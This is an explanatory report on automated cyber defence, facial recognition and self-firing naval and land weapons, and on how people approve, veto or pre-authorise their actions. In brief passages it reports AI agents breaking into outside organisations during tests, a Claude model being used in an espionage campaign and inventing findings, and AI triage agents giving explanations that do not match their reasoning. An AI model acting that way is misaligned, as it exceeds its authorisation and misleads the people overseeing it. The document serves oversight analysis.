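# Cybersecurity, surveillance and military systems that already act continuously, and how people oversee them

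## What it means for a system to act without waiting for a person

Some of the systems used to defend computer networks, police public places or protect ships run around the clock, and some of these act on what they detect before anyone has looked at it. People still control them, but they do much of this before or after the system acts, by choosing its settings, switching it on and reviewing its records. How much a person decides at the moment of action varies greatly between fields.

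In network defence, automated systems block distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many machines until real visitors cannot get through. Cloudflare, a US company that carries and protects web traffic for other organisations, counted 18.2 million network-layer DDoS attacks in its threat report for the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,226 an hour, and its filter handled them without human intervention. The system, described in Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, samples passing traffic and checks it against rules for known attack patterns. When traffic matches, the system identifies which features the hostile packets share, writes a rule to block that combination and installs the rule in the network. The rule expires shortly after the attack stops. Detection and blocking together take up to three seconds on average.

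One Monday in spring 2026, police set up temporary cameras in Victoria, central London, beside a van and signs announcing live facial recognition. Software compared each passer-by's face with a watchlist of people the police were looking for. Within an hour an alert reached an officer in the van, and officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Police later said the alert concerned restrictions a court had imposed on him, not an arrest warrant, so the match may well have been correct.

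US Navy ships carry Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, to stop missiles that have got past all other defences. According to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15*, the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them.

### Alerts, recommendations and actions

A system operates continuously if it runs without scheduled stops and handles each new event as it comes, without pausing for a person to decide. London's facial recognition cameras only partly meet this definition. Police pack up the van at the end of a deployment, and while it is running, the system compares faces without a pause but any action after a match waits for an officer. The term therefore fits a step in a process better than a whole system, and it is useful to ask which steps of a given system run continuously.

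An alert is a message that the system has found a match or a threat, and a person or another program may act on it. The system sends an alert when a score passes a threshold. In facial recognition, the score measures how similar two faces are, and the police choose the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts (alerts about someone who is not the person on the list) but misses more wanted people, according to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

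A recommendation proposes what to do, such as disconnecting a particular computer. Targeting software falls into this category because it finds, ranks or proposes targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person. An action, such as blocking a packet or firing a gun, changes something outside the system.

The difference between a system that raises an alert and one that acts can be a single setting. A Cloudflare rule detects the same requests whether the customer sets it to "Log", which only records them, or to "Block", which turns them away.

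Even a system that only raises alerts has consequences. The software measures every face that passes, although according to the government guide it immediately deletes the data of people who don't match anyone. Critics cited by The Star object that this treats every passer-by as a potential suspect. Having an officer carefully check each alert does not address their objection, which is to the scanning itself.

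### Who decides, and when

Approval in each case, often called "human in the loop", means that a person must agree before the system carries out each action. British police describe live facial recognition this way. A document published by a UK Parliament committee lists three separate decisions that the officer makes after an alert: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to engage with the person, and what action to take, if any. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, a short public explainer, gives a looser description in which the alert goes to an engagement team, "who will then speak to the person of interest". The officer may well decide to do nothing on the first account, while on the second the conversation more or less follows from the alert. Procedures alone cannot show which account is closer to what happens on the street.

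Under supervision with a veto ("human on the loop"), the system acts unless a person watching it stops it. This arrangement is old. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the fire control of Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile whose development began in the 1960s, as automatic and "manned only to intervene in automatic process".

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Horowitz (2025) points out that US policy does not require approval for each attack, although officials and commentators often assume it does.

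A person can authorise a whole class of actions in advance through settings, rules or orders, and the system applies that permission to cases nobody has seen yet. For example, a customer who sets Cloudflare's filter to block has agreed to the loss of packets that no one has sent yet. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe the same arrangement for the automatic defence of power grids, where people approve the design and its limits but not each response. They argue that a regulator who asks who cut off part of the network during an incident may find that no person did so at that moment, and that responsibility is spread across designers, vendors, owners and operators.

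Most systems mix these roles. Police authorise the London van's use in advance by choosing the place, the watchlist and the threshold, but an officer must then approve the approach to a particular person. Phalanx can complete its whole sequence alone, but *Last line of defense*, a page by its maker, RTX, also describes control stations on the current version that let operators identify a target by eye before the gun engages it.

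The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, shows that a system's ability to act by itself doesn't determine the operator's role. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drone can execute an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. This is the company's account of its own product and would need independent confirmation. If it is accurate, the operator's role depends on design choices, settings and orders, and an engineer could take the drone apart to learn what it can do, but not how its users run it.

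### Automation, machine learning and adaptation

A system does not need artificial intelligence in the current sense to act without waiting for a person. In automation, a machine follows rules, and people may have written all of them. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from examples that developers supply. The Phalanx gun went through operational tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, and the Navy first installed it on a ship in service in 1980. A gun can act alone, and kill, using only a radar that measures position and speed and fixed criteria for what counts as a threat. The facial recognition system among the opening cases does depend on a learned model, which developers train on large numbers of face images, but it passes its result to a police officer.

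Yazdinejad and colleagues also set aside the technical method and ask where the authority to decide lies, but they draw the line differently. They call a system "agentic" when it chooses among several permitted responses according to context; a system that follows a fixed playbook only speeds up execution. Cloudflare's filter is hard to classify this way. Cloudflare's *FAQ* describes its rules as heuristics, which suggests a fixed playbook, but the filter writes a new blocking rule for each attack, and no one reads that rule beforehand. A simpler test is whether a person agreed to the particular block, and in this case no one did.

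The term "adaptation" is even more confusing, because it covers any change in a system's behaviour that comes from data received in use, and at least four mechanisms produce such changes.

- Feedback control corrects an output against a fixed goal. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold, and its rule stays the same all winter.
- A recalculated baseline shifts what counts as normal. A bank that watches for unusual card payments will stop querying large ones some months after a customer has begun to spend more.
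- An update pushed by the maker replaces part of the system from outside, as when a phone installs new software overnight.
- A model that retrains itself while running changes its own decision rule. A phone keyboard that picks up its owner's slang and starts to suggest it works this way.

These present an overseer with very different problems. Tests done before deployment remain a fair guide to a system that uses only feedback control. A baseline can drift, and a patient attacker can shift it by raising activity a little each week. The maker has presumably checked an update, but the users may not have, and it can reach thousands of installations at once. Once a model retrains itself, it differs somewhat from the version that was tested.

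Public documents on the opening cases suggest that deployed systems use the simpler methods on the list. Phalanx aims its gun by feedback control, which the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* (2018) lists as "closed-loop spotting". The radar tracks both the target and the gun's own rounds, and the gun corrects its aim by the difference. Cloudflare's temporary rules respond to current traffic and then disappear, which is closer to feedback than to learning. The British guide describes a face model that developers trained beforehand, and if police do delete unmatched faces at once, those faces cannot be used to retrain it later. None of these documents describes a model that retrains itself in service, but they are short public texts, so the omission is weak evidence. Yazdinejad and colleagues put "learn" at the end of their cycle for agentic cyber defence, but they regard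 fully agentic systems as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

### The intervention window

How useful a veto is depends on how much time someone has to use it. This time, the intervention window, starts when a person can see what the system is about to do and ends when the system acts.

Suppose that a missile flies straight at a ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The crew's display shows it at a distance of 5 kilometres, and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres. The window is then

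(5,000 − 1,500) / 300 = 11.7 seconds.

The firing distance is close to the 1,490 metres that NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives as the maximum effective range of the gun's ammunition. The other two figures are round numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If the display shows the missile at 10 kilometres, the crew has 28 seconds. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles as half a mile to one mile per second. At those speeds, a missile covers the original 3.5 kilometres in 2.2 to 4.3 seconds.

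Within that time the operator has to notice the track, judge whether it is really a missile, decide what to do and press a control. Any delay before the display shows the track shortens that time, and if several missiles arrive together, the operator has to judge them all within it. A mistaken veto is also dangerous because, in the slow case, the missile reaches the ship only five seconds after entering firing range.

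Computer intrusions usually leave more time. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, found that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they accessed to another, an interval it calls "breakout time". Half an hour is enough to wake an analyst and ask for approval. However, the fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion, also reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026), data theft began within four minutes. These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells fast response. Defenders may also have less time than this to respond, because breakout time is counted from the intruder's first access, which may be well before anyone notices. An organisation that plans for the average can keep a person in each decision, but preparing for a 27-second breakout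 means authorising some responses in advance.

The frequency of flooding attacks is a better argument for blocking them automatically than their short duration. At more than two attacks a second, no staff could approve each response. Cloudflare reports that 96 per cent of the quarter's network-layer attacks ended in under ten minutes, and adds that most were over long before an analyst could have seen the alert. But an analyst can read an alert in much less than ten minutes, so the figure does not establish that claim.

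On the street, an officer who stands 40 metres from the person and walks at 1.3 metres per second needs about half a minute to get there, and can look at the two photographs again on the way or stop walking. What happens when time runs out matters more than this extra time. A system that needs approval does nothing if the officer is slow or doubtful, whereas a gun that a person can only veto fires if that person hesitates.

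### Hard cases

A landmine can lie in place for months and then explode without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. By the terms above, it operates continuously, whoever lays it authorises its use in advance, its intervention window is zero, and it does not adapt. A News, in its account of the November 2026 arms-control conference in Geneva, reports that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The same is true of a mine. One could reply that a mine does not select a target, since it responds to pressure and identifies nothing. The Department of Defense avoids the argument by excluding mines from its directive, and the international convention on conventional weapons deals with them in a separate protocol. Mines fall outside the debate on autonomous weapons largely because older rules already cover them. The directive also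 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the Pentagon's definition does not help classify a network filter.

A spam filter also meets the definitions. It runs all day, moves messages without a person's approval, and in some versions retrains itself whenever the user marks a message as junk. Hardly anyone worries about it, because users can usually retrieve a wrongly filtered message from a folder. Whether a system acts without waiting for a person therefore doesn't show how dangerous it is. The definitions don't cover how much harm a wrong action does or whether anyone can undo it.

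AI laboratories' agents broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated in August. These agents also acted without approval in each case, but nobody had deployed them for defence or authorised the break-ins. The break-ins were therefore failures of containment, and the agents are not examples of the systems described here.

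Technical documents describe what a system can do but not how its users run it. Operating figures and outside evaluations record performance, but only for the settings and outcomes that someone chose to measure. Accident inquiries reconstruct a single failure in detail without showing how often such failures occur. Experiments can isolate why supervisors make mistakes, though under artificial conditions. Leaks and testimony reveal practices that nobody publishes, but they are hard to check. Rules establish what an organisation must do, and audits establish whether its records show that it did, but this leaves much unknown about what an operator did in the seconds available.

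## Cyber defence that blocks and isolates on its own: what the technical documents show

A flood filter blocks traffic from strangers, and a mistaken block may delay a visitor by only a few seconds. Other defensive software locks employees out of their accounts or cuts their computers off from the network. The companies that sell these products publish manuals explaining what triggers an action, how staff can undo it and which settings a customer can change. They also supply most of the figures on how well the products work, and they benefit when those figures are favourable.

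### Filtering traffic floods

Cloudflare's filter analyses samples of traffic outside the main flow, so its checks do not delay visitors. It takes fields from network packets, such as the source and destination addresses, the port numbers (which indicate what service a packet is for) and the packet rate. It takes details from web requests, such as the browser type and the page address. It also counts the error codes that the customer's server returns, since a server failing under load returns more of them.

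An attack's fingerprint is the set of features that the filter uses in its temporary blocking rule. Suppose 40,000 hijacked cameras each send a few packets to one website. Blocking any one address would stop very little of the attack, so Cloudflare's software leaves the source address out of the fingerprint when an attack comes from many addresses. The fingerprint might instead be an unusual combination of port and packet settings. The software then sends the rule to wherever in the network it can block the traffic most efficiently.

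A harmless program may share the fingerprint. Cloudflare warns that old applications and faulty client software can look like an attack, and that acting against them by mistake can cause outages. It therefore advises Enterprise customers to set every rule to "Log" first, review the traffic the rules would have stopped, adjust the rules and only then turn on blocking. Cloudflare reserves "Log" for Enterprise accounts, so on other plans the filter blocks from the start, and customers will probably learn of a wrong block from a complaint.

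Cloudflare also chooses each rule's default action, which may be to block a request or to make the visitor pass a test first. The thresholds vary by rule, data centre and fingerprint. Cloudflare considers the numbers of little use to customers, so it offers them a sensitivity level instead, which they can lower after a mistake. Customers therefore authorise blocking in advance without knowing how much traffic will trigger it. They can see flagged traffic afterwards in an analytics dashboard. The rule expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to lift the block, but visitors whose requests were refused have to try again.

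These temporary rules respond only to the attack in progress. A further feature, Adaptive DDoS Protection, compares new traffic with a baseline of the customer's usual traffic, which it recalculates every day over a seven-day window, separately for features such as the country of origin. Cloudflare explains that the calculation discards the highest 5 per cent of rates to remove outliers. If the filter measures at even intervals, a burst shorter than 8.4 hours (5 per cent of a week) does not change the baseline, but an attacker who kept traffic high for longer could raise it. A three-day sale at an online shop would also raise it, which would be useful. Only Enterprise customers who buy an add-on get all the adaptive rules.

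In the third quarter of 2026, 98 per cent of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare counted stayed below one gigabit per second, which is still more than enough to overwhelm a single server. Only 251, or about one in 72,500, exceeded one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second, down from 805 in the second quarter. Cloudflare's report does not identify the quarter's largest attack. A flood of 31.4 terabits per second set a record in late 2025 and lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). The Hacker News dates it to November, but Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack* gives 19 December.

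An analyst would barely have opened the alert by the time a 35-second flood ended, but a filter that needs three seconds can still block most of it. Cloudflare also recorded an attack in the third quarter that lasted 49.7 hours. People have plenty of time to change the settings during an attack that long, but the website might well be down before they finish writing the first rule by hand.

These reports don't show what share of attacks the filter handles without staff. Cloudflare describes all 18.2 million of the quarter's attacks as "autonomously mitigated", but that total excludes any attacks the filter missed. Techzine adds that the campaign of late 2025 triggered no internal alerts, so nothing prompted Cloudflare's staff to look at it at the time. Vendors' totals also differ widely. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that NetScout, another vendor, counted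 9.1 million attacks worldwide from January to June 2026, while Cloudflare (2026) counted 23.2 million at the network layer in the same months. Each company presumably sees mostly its own customers' traffic and decides for itself where one attack ends and the next begins.

### Containing accounts and devices

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, monitors a company's computers, email and user accounts. One of its functions, automatic attack disruption, can act against the company's own staff accounts and machines when its analysis indicates that an intruder is using them.

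The software first joins signals from these sources into a single incident. An employee's sign-in from a new country, a new rule that forwards her email and a burst of connections from her laptop each have innocent explanations, but all three within an hour are much harder to explain. The software then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls and contains them. According to Microsoft, it can disable an account in the company's directory, or leave it active there but have protected computers refuse it. It can also block all communication with a suspicious device. A newer action, which Microsoft labels a preview, isolates a computer from nearly everything except the security services that staff need to investigate.

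Nobody at the customer approves each of these actions. Microsoft requires a "confidence" of at least 99 per cent, which it defines as precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks. New detectors first run in audit mode, and Microsoft releases those that meet its standard in stages. The company measures precision on real customer data, and its own experts and models help determine which hits were correct. An outsider would need access to the same incidents to check the figure.

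In a case Microsoft published about QNET, a direct-selling company, two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20 about a legitimate Windows tool that was running an attacker's script on one computer. The software decided on isolation at 09:25:02, started it at 09:25:16 and completed it at 09:25:28. Joining and weighing the signals took 102 of these 128 seconds. An analyst who was watching would have had 26 seconds to intervene, if the screen had shown the decision at once.

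The 128 seconds start at detection, but the intrusion may have begun much earlier. Microsoft's timeline has the user opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its list of attack techniques puts this at about 09:23. If the timeline is right, the attacker's code may have been on the machine for most of an hour before anything reacted.

Staff can reverse all of these actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes an Action center page that lists automatic and manual actions together, where an analyst can enable an account again or release a device. Isolation also ends by itself after a time limit. Someone has to be on duty to undo an action, and doing so doesn't recover the working hours already lost. An attacker could even exploit the automatic blocking by staging suspicious behaviour under the account of an employee the company cannot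 spare.

Customers have fewer choices before the software acts. A security administrator can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices or network addresses, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. To turn the whole function off, a customer must open a support case and give a reason. The customer then still receives the alerts, but the software takes no automatic action. None of these options changes the 99 per cent threshold.

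Each group of devices has an automation level. The page on exclusions says that all remediation actions require approval at the "Semi" level, but Microsoft's configuration guide states that "Semi" lets automatic attack disruption go ahead without manual approval. An administrator who had read only the page on exclusions could believe that a person approves each containment when nobody does. The guide also warns that other automation in the company may switch an account back on while the attacker is still using it, for example a script that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account.

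Defender adapts mainly through updates from Microsoft, which trains its models on threat intelligence, data from its products and customers' past incidents, and keeps releasing new detectors. Customers benefit from what Microsoft learns from many more attacks than they would see themselves. They also depend on Microsoft to check its updates, because one faulty file from a supplier can disable many organisations at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025.

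### Why rare attacks make automatic blocking difficult

A precision of 99 per cent is a much stricter standard than it may seem. Suppose that a company's systems record 50 million events a day, such as sign-ins, file openings and network connections. Five of them are real attacks, and the detector catches all five. It raises a false alarm only once in every million harmless events. Each day it then produces

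50,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 wrong blocks

and 5 right ones. Its precision is 5 / 55, or about 9 per cent. Ten out of eleven blocks hit something harmless, simply because harmless events outnumber attacks by ten million to one.

To reach 99 per cent precision with the same five attacks a day, the detector could make only one mistake for every 99 correct blocks. That is about one false alarm every 20 days, or one in roughly a billion events. Hardly any test of a single event is that accurate, which is a strong reason for Defender to judge whole incidents. If combining signals reduces the 50 million daily events to 5,000 possible incidents, the detector can reach the same precision with one false alarm in about 99,000 incidents.

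Requiring two tests to agree also helps. If each errs once in 30,000 events and their errors are independent, both err on the same event only once in 900 million. In practice the errors often coincide. For example, an administrator who runs an unusual script at midnight may trip both tests for the same reason.

Precision also varies with how often a customer is attacked. A detector that makes 99 correct blocks for each wrong one at a typical company has a precision of 99 per cent. At a company with a tenth as many attacks and the same amount of ordinary activity, it would make 9.9 correct blocks for each wrong one, and its precision would fall to 91 per cent. Precision does not measure how many attacks a detector misses, so a detector that acted only on the most obvious attacks could stay above 99 per cent while missing all the others.

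How many wrong blocks a company can tolerate depends on what a block does. Wrongly making fifty visitors a day pass a test before they reach a website is a nuisance, but if a product wrongly stopped fifty employees a day from signing in, most companies would switch it off within a week.

### Learning what is normal in one network

Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that learns what each device and user normally does, which it calls a "pattern of life". An accountant's laptop might usually connect to the mail server, a printer and the finance database. If it starts contacting hundreds of other machines at night, the software treats this as an anomaly even if it matches no known attack, so it can catch new kinds of attack. But this approach is especially prone to false alarms, because attacks are rare and most unusual behaviour is innocent. People change jobs, install software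 and work late.

Darktrace deals with this partly by varying the severity of its responses. According to Darktrace, the software can block one kind of connection from a device, such as all outgoing file transfers on a particular port, or restrict the device to its own normal pattern of activity or that of similar devices. For a more serious threat, it can stop all the device's incoming or outgoing traffic or quarantine it entirely, and it can send orders to another company's firewall. IT Brief UK describes how the software might start with a light response and escalate when the attacker changes tactics.

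Software that restricts the laptop to its normal pattern lets the accountant keep working during a false alarm, but does little against an intruder who copies the finance database over the connection the accountant uses every day.

The baseline has to move because a company's habits change, and an intruder could take advantage of this. Suppose, using a simplified rule that is not Darktrace's own, that a laptop sends 200 megabytes a day and an alarm sounds when it sends more than twice the previous week's average. An intruder who raises the amount by 10 per cent a week never sets off the alarm, and after about 24 weeks the laptop is sending ten times as much as at the start. A product that compares many measures at once would be harder to fool, and few intruders would want to wait six months. An intruder who was there before the customer installed the software may have an easier time, since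 the software could learn the intrusion as normal.

The customer decides how much the software may do alone. In "Human Confirmation" mode, it proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it, while in autonomous mode it acts without approval. Customers can also limit automatic action to certain times, devices or events. A company could, for example, require approval during office hours and let the software act alone at night. Darktrace reports that many organisations start with confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks, but it doesn't give a number. Its product page doesn't explain what record the software keeps of its actions or how staff can lift a block.

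Darktrace argues for automatic mode by describing an attack on a customer whose system still required human confirmation. Nobody approved the proposed response, so it was not carried out. The case fairly illustrates the risk of requiring approval, but a vendor has little reason to publish the opposite case, in which an analyst rightly refused a proposed block.

### Agents that investigate and close alerts

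Detectors produce more alerts than most security teams can read, and vendors now offer agents that go through them. These agents connect a large language model to tools such as log searches. If an alert reports a sign-in from Lisbon at three in the morning, an agent might check whether the employee has used that device before, whether she confirmed the sign-in on her phone, and how the account was used next. It then writes a verdict with reasons and either closes the alert or passes it to a person. Some agents can also order containment.

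The settings determine which steps need approval. D3 Security, a small vendor, lets customers choose from four modes for each class of alert.

- In "Deterministic" mode, the platform follows fixed rules and the model has no part in carrying out a response.
- In "AI-Assisted" mode, the agent investigates and recommends a plan, and a person approves each response action.
- In "AI-Led" mode, the agent carries out low-risk commands itself, and a person approves the consequential ones.
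- In "Autonomous" mode, the agent investigates and responds from start to finish within limits on command risk that the customer has set beforehand.

For example, a customer could let an agent close junk mail reports by itself but require approval before it disables a director's account. This gives more precise control than a single switch for the whole system, but someone must correctly judge in advance which commands are risky.

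Closing an alert can also be risky, even though it changes nothing on the network. A user will complain if an agent wrongly disconnects their computer, but if the agent wrongly closes an alert, the attack continues. Staff can reopen the alert, but they have no reason to look at it again unless something draws their attention to it.

Many teams therefore keep a person at this step. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells such agents, 57 per cent of users required a person to review every verdict before closure, and 40 per cent had senior analysts check a sample. Reviewing every verdict takes much of the time the agent saves. At one minute each, 1,000 verdicts a day would take nearly 17 hours to review. A reviewer in a hurry may also accept what the agent wrote without checking it.

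In the same survey, 30 per cent of users estimated that the agent agreed with an experienced analyst at least 90 per cent of the time, 44 per cent estimated 70 to 89 per cent, and 22 per cent estimated 50 to 69 per cent. A high agreement rate can hide missed attacks, so the important figure is the share of real attacks that the agent passes on to analysts. If 2 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, an agent that closed every alert as harmless would miss both but still agree with a perfect analyst 99.8 per cent of the time.

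*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), published by the US training organisation SANS Institute, found that only 25 per cent of organisations track the share of real threats that their AI tools catch, and 17 per cent formally track the false-positive rate. More of them, 45 per cent, track savings in time and cost. In the same survey, 63 per cent of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and about two-thirds said that an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year.

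It is harder to tell how agents adapt than how the other products do. In its autonomous mode, D3's platform has a "self-learning pipeline" that tunes its confidence. This may be close to a system that changes its own decision rule while running, but the phrase could also describe something much simpler. An agent can also change when the company that supplies its language model replaces the model. An agent's written reasons give a reviewer something to check, but a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its verdict. Reviewers should therefore be able to see which searches the agent ran and what they returned.

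### The argument from attackers' speed

Vendors often argue that people are too slow because attackers now use AI. Their best-known example is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. By its estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. Outside researchers, some of whom Ars Technica quoted that month, doubted that the model had been so independent and compared it to hacking tools that have automated such work for years. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could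 look for. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It also corrected an early claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second, which an ordinary script can easily manage. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, it mainly shows that the attackers needed fewer people, which could mean more attacks. It doesn't show how long defenders have between noticing an intruder and suffering damage, which CrowdStrike's breakout times address more directly.

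### How many customers let the software act

Most security teams say they still require human approval before AI acts. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70 per cent require human approval, and 13 per cent use AI only for recommendations. Darktrace says it surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. The company sells automatic response and would probably have preferred a higher number, which makes the 14 per cent figure somewhat more credible.

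Other surveys give figures between 7 and 32 per cent, but they measure different things. In Bromiley's survey, 7 per cent of practitioners described their AI deployment as fully autonomous. OPSWAT, a security vendor, cites SANS data in which 13 per cent had adopted full automation, although 90 per cent used automated detection tools. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) summarises a survey by Kai, another vendor, in which 32 per cent of organisations allowed automated remediation without approval. Kai asked mainly about fixing known software weaknesses, where a mistake is usually less urgent than during an intrusion. The SANS surveys are more independent than the vendors' own, but not wholly so, since Bromiley works for Prophet Security. An outside test that counted wrong blocks as well as missed attacks would be stronger evidence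 than any of these surveys.

Having an agent also doesn't mean relying on it. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79 per cent of respondents in security operations used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow. Darktrace states that 85 per cent of its customers deploy detection and autonomous response together, but this figure presumably includes customers in human confirmation mode, so it doesn't show how many let the software act on its own.

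These surveys may still understate how much software acts alone. Their questions are about "AI", and a respondent may not think of a flood filter that has been blocking traffic since the company signed up, or of a containment function that came with a Microsoft subscription. Answers also vary with the respondent's job. In Darktrace's survey, 18 per cent of chief information security officers said that AI could act independently, but only 9 per cent of threat analysts did. Darktrace suspects that the executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed. That is plausible, since analysts work with these tools every day, but analysts mainly see the alerts that reach a person and may never hear of the traffic that a filter dropped.

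## Weapons that can engage on their own: what the technical documents show

Armed forces publish much less about weapons that fire by themselves than Cloudflare does about its flood filter, where customers can look up what each setting does. Military fact sheets, training texts and manufacturers' brochures describe the sequence from sensor to shot, but the exact criteria for firing are mostly secret.

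Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 first prompted the US military to automate parts of its air defence, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). By the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE was turning radar reports into tracks and showing operators which defences could reach a target. The operators then ordered the attack. Later systems could also start the attack themselves. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, names four that have been in service for decades and can select and engage targets "under defined conditions": the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship system, the Patriot missile system and weapons of the Harpy class. Those conditions differ a good deal between weapons.

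### The Phalanx gun at sea and on land

Phalanx has two radars. One searches the surroundings and filters out stationary objects, while the other tracks a single target and measures its direction and speed. In automatic mode, a computer evaluates targets and fires the gun without human input. In manual mode, the system still searches and evaluates targets, but it displays a recommendation to fire, and an operator at a control panel fires the gun. Manual mode therefore adds human approval only at the last step, and the operator decides largely on information that the computer has selected.

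General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the company that builds the gun, lists anti-ship missiles, aircraft, small fast boats, helicopters and surface mines as targets and advertises "completely autonomous" operation. The U.S. Navy fact sheet describes the automatic sequence for anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, but lists boats and helicopters separately, as targets that a newer version can also counter with the help of an optical sensor. Radar can pick out a missile by its speed, but it can't tell whether a small boat belongs to an attacker or a fisherman. The newer version, which the Navy first installed in 1999, expanded the list of targets and also gave people more to do, adding control stations for identifying targets by eye.

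The gun cannot fire for long. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and against missiles it fires 4,500 a minute, so a full magazine lasts

1,550 / 4,500 = 0.34 minutes, or about 21 seconds.

A fault in automatic mode could still kill people in that time, but the gun could do no more damage until the crew reloaded it.

The US Army adopted the gun in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, and its crews work differently there. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009), an article on an army website, describes soldiers in an operations cell who watch the airspace and approve fire, and sailors at the gun who make a last check that the target isn't a friendly aircraft. The gun fires only at shells inside a defined threat zone. It could work without either human check, but the army probably keeps them because helicopters and transport planes come and go at a base all day.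 Crews also have a little more time, since a mortar shell on a high arc can stay in the air for 20 seconds or longer.

The land version also uses different ammunition. Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but on land they could fall on a town, so Raytheon's *Land-Based Phalanx Weapon System* (2006) specifies self-destructing rounds. The same brochure lists a manual override. An army handbook hosted by FAS explains that, besides the gun, the land system has a part that only warns people to take cover. A false warning sends people to shelter unnecessarily, so there is much less reason to have someone approve it.

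StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012), a short item on a military news site, says that the land system "works 24/7" and that hired civilians, usually retired sailors, often operate it. Soldiers still train with the gun. CENTCOM's *5-5 ADA (31st ADA BDE) C-RAM Live Fire Exercise* (2025) shows a unit firing it in Texas in August 2025.

One public record of its use comes from Kabul airport during the US withdrawal in August 2021. Defense Daily reported that of five rockets aimed at the airfield, the gun destroyed one, three landed outside, and one landed inside without harming anyone. The system has no reason to fire at rockets that will miss the base, so it should be judged on the other two, of which it stopped one. It is unclear from the report whether the gun missed the second rocket, could not reach it or was not permitted to fire.

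### Aegis and the rules its crews write

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its missiles and guns. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Software merges reports from several sensors into a single track for each object. Operators then select a weapon, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships.

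The crew can also hand over that step in advance. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, operators control Aegis through "doctrine statements", which are automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. The Navy does not publish real ones, but an invented statement might read: if a track is within 30 kilometres, moves faster than 250 metres per second, heads for the ship and sends no friendly identification signal, fire two missiles. If the crew ended it with "recommend two missiles" instead, the software would wait for an operator.

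Such a rule is hard to write well. An airliner at cruising altitude flies at about 250 metres per second and carries no military identification equipment, so a crew using the invented rule near an air route would have to think beforehand to add a condition on altitude or on the airliner's civilian signal. An officer who approves each launch might notice the airliner at the time, but only if the display shows it clearly enough and the officer is not under too much pressure.

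Crews normally require an operator's approval before the system fires. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, describes a fictional Aegis destroyer on a peacetime mission. Its crew has set the system to require operator permission and has disabled the missile launchers with a key-operated fire inhibit switch. Montgomery calls this practice "standard operating procedure". In the story, missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, the crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds, and the ship is lost.

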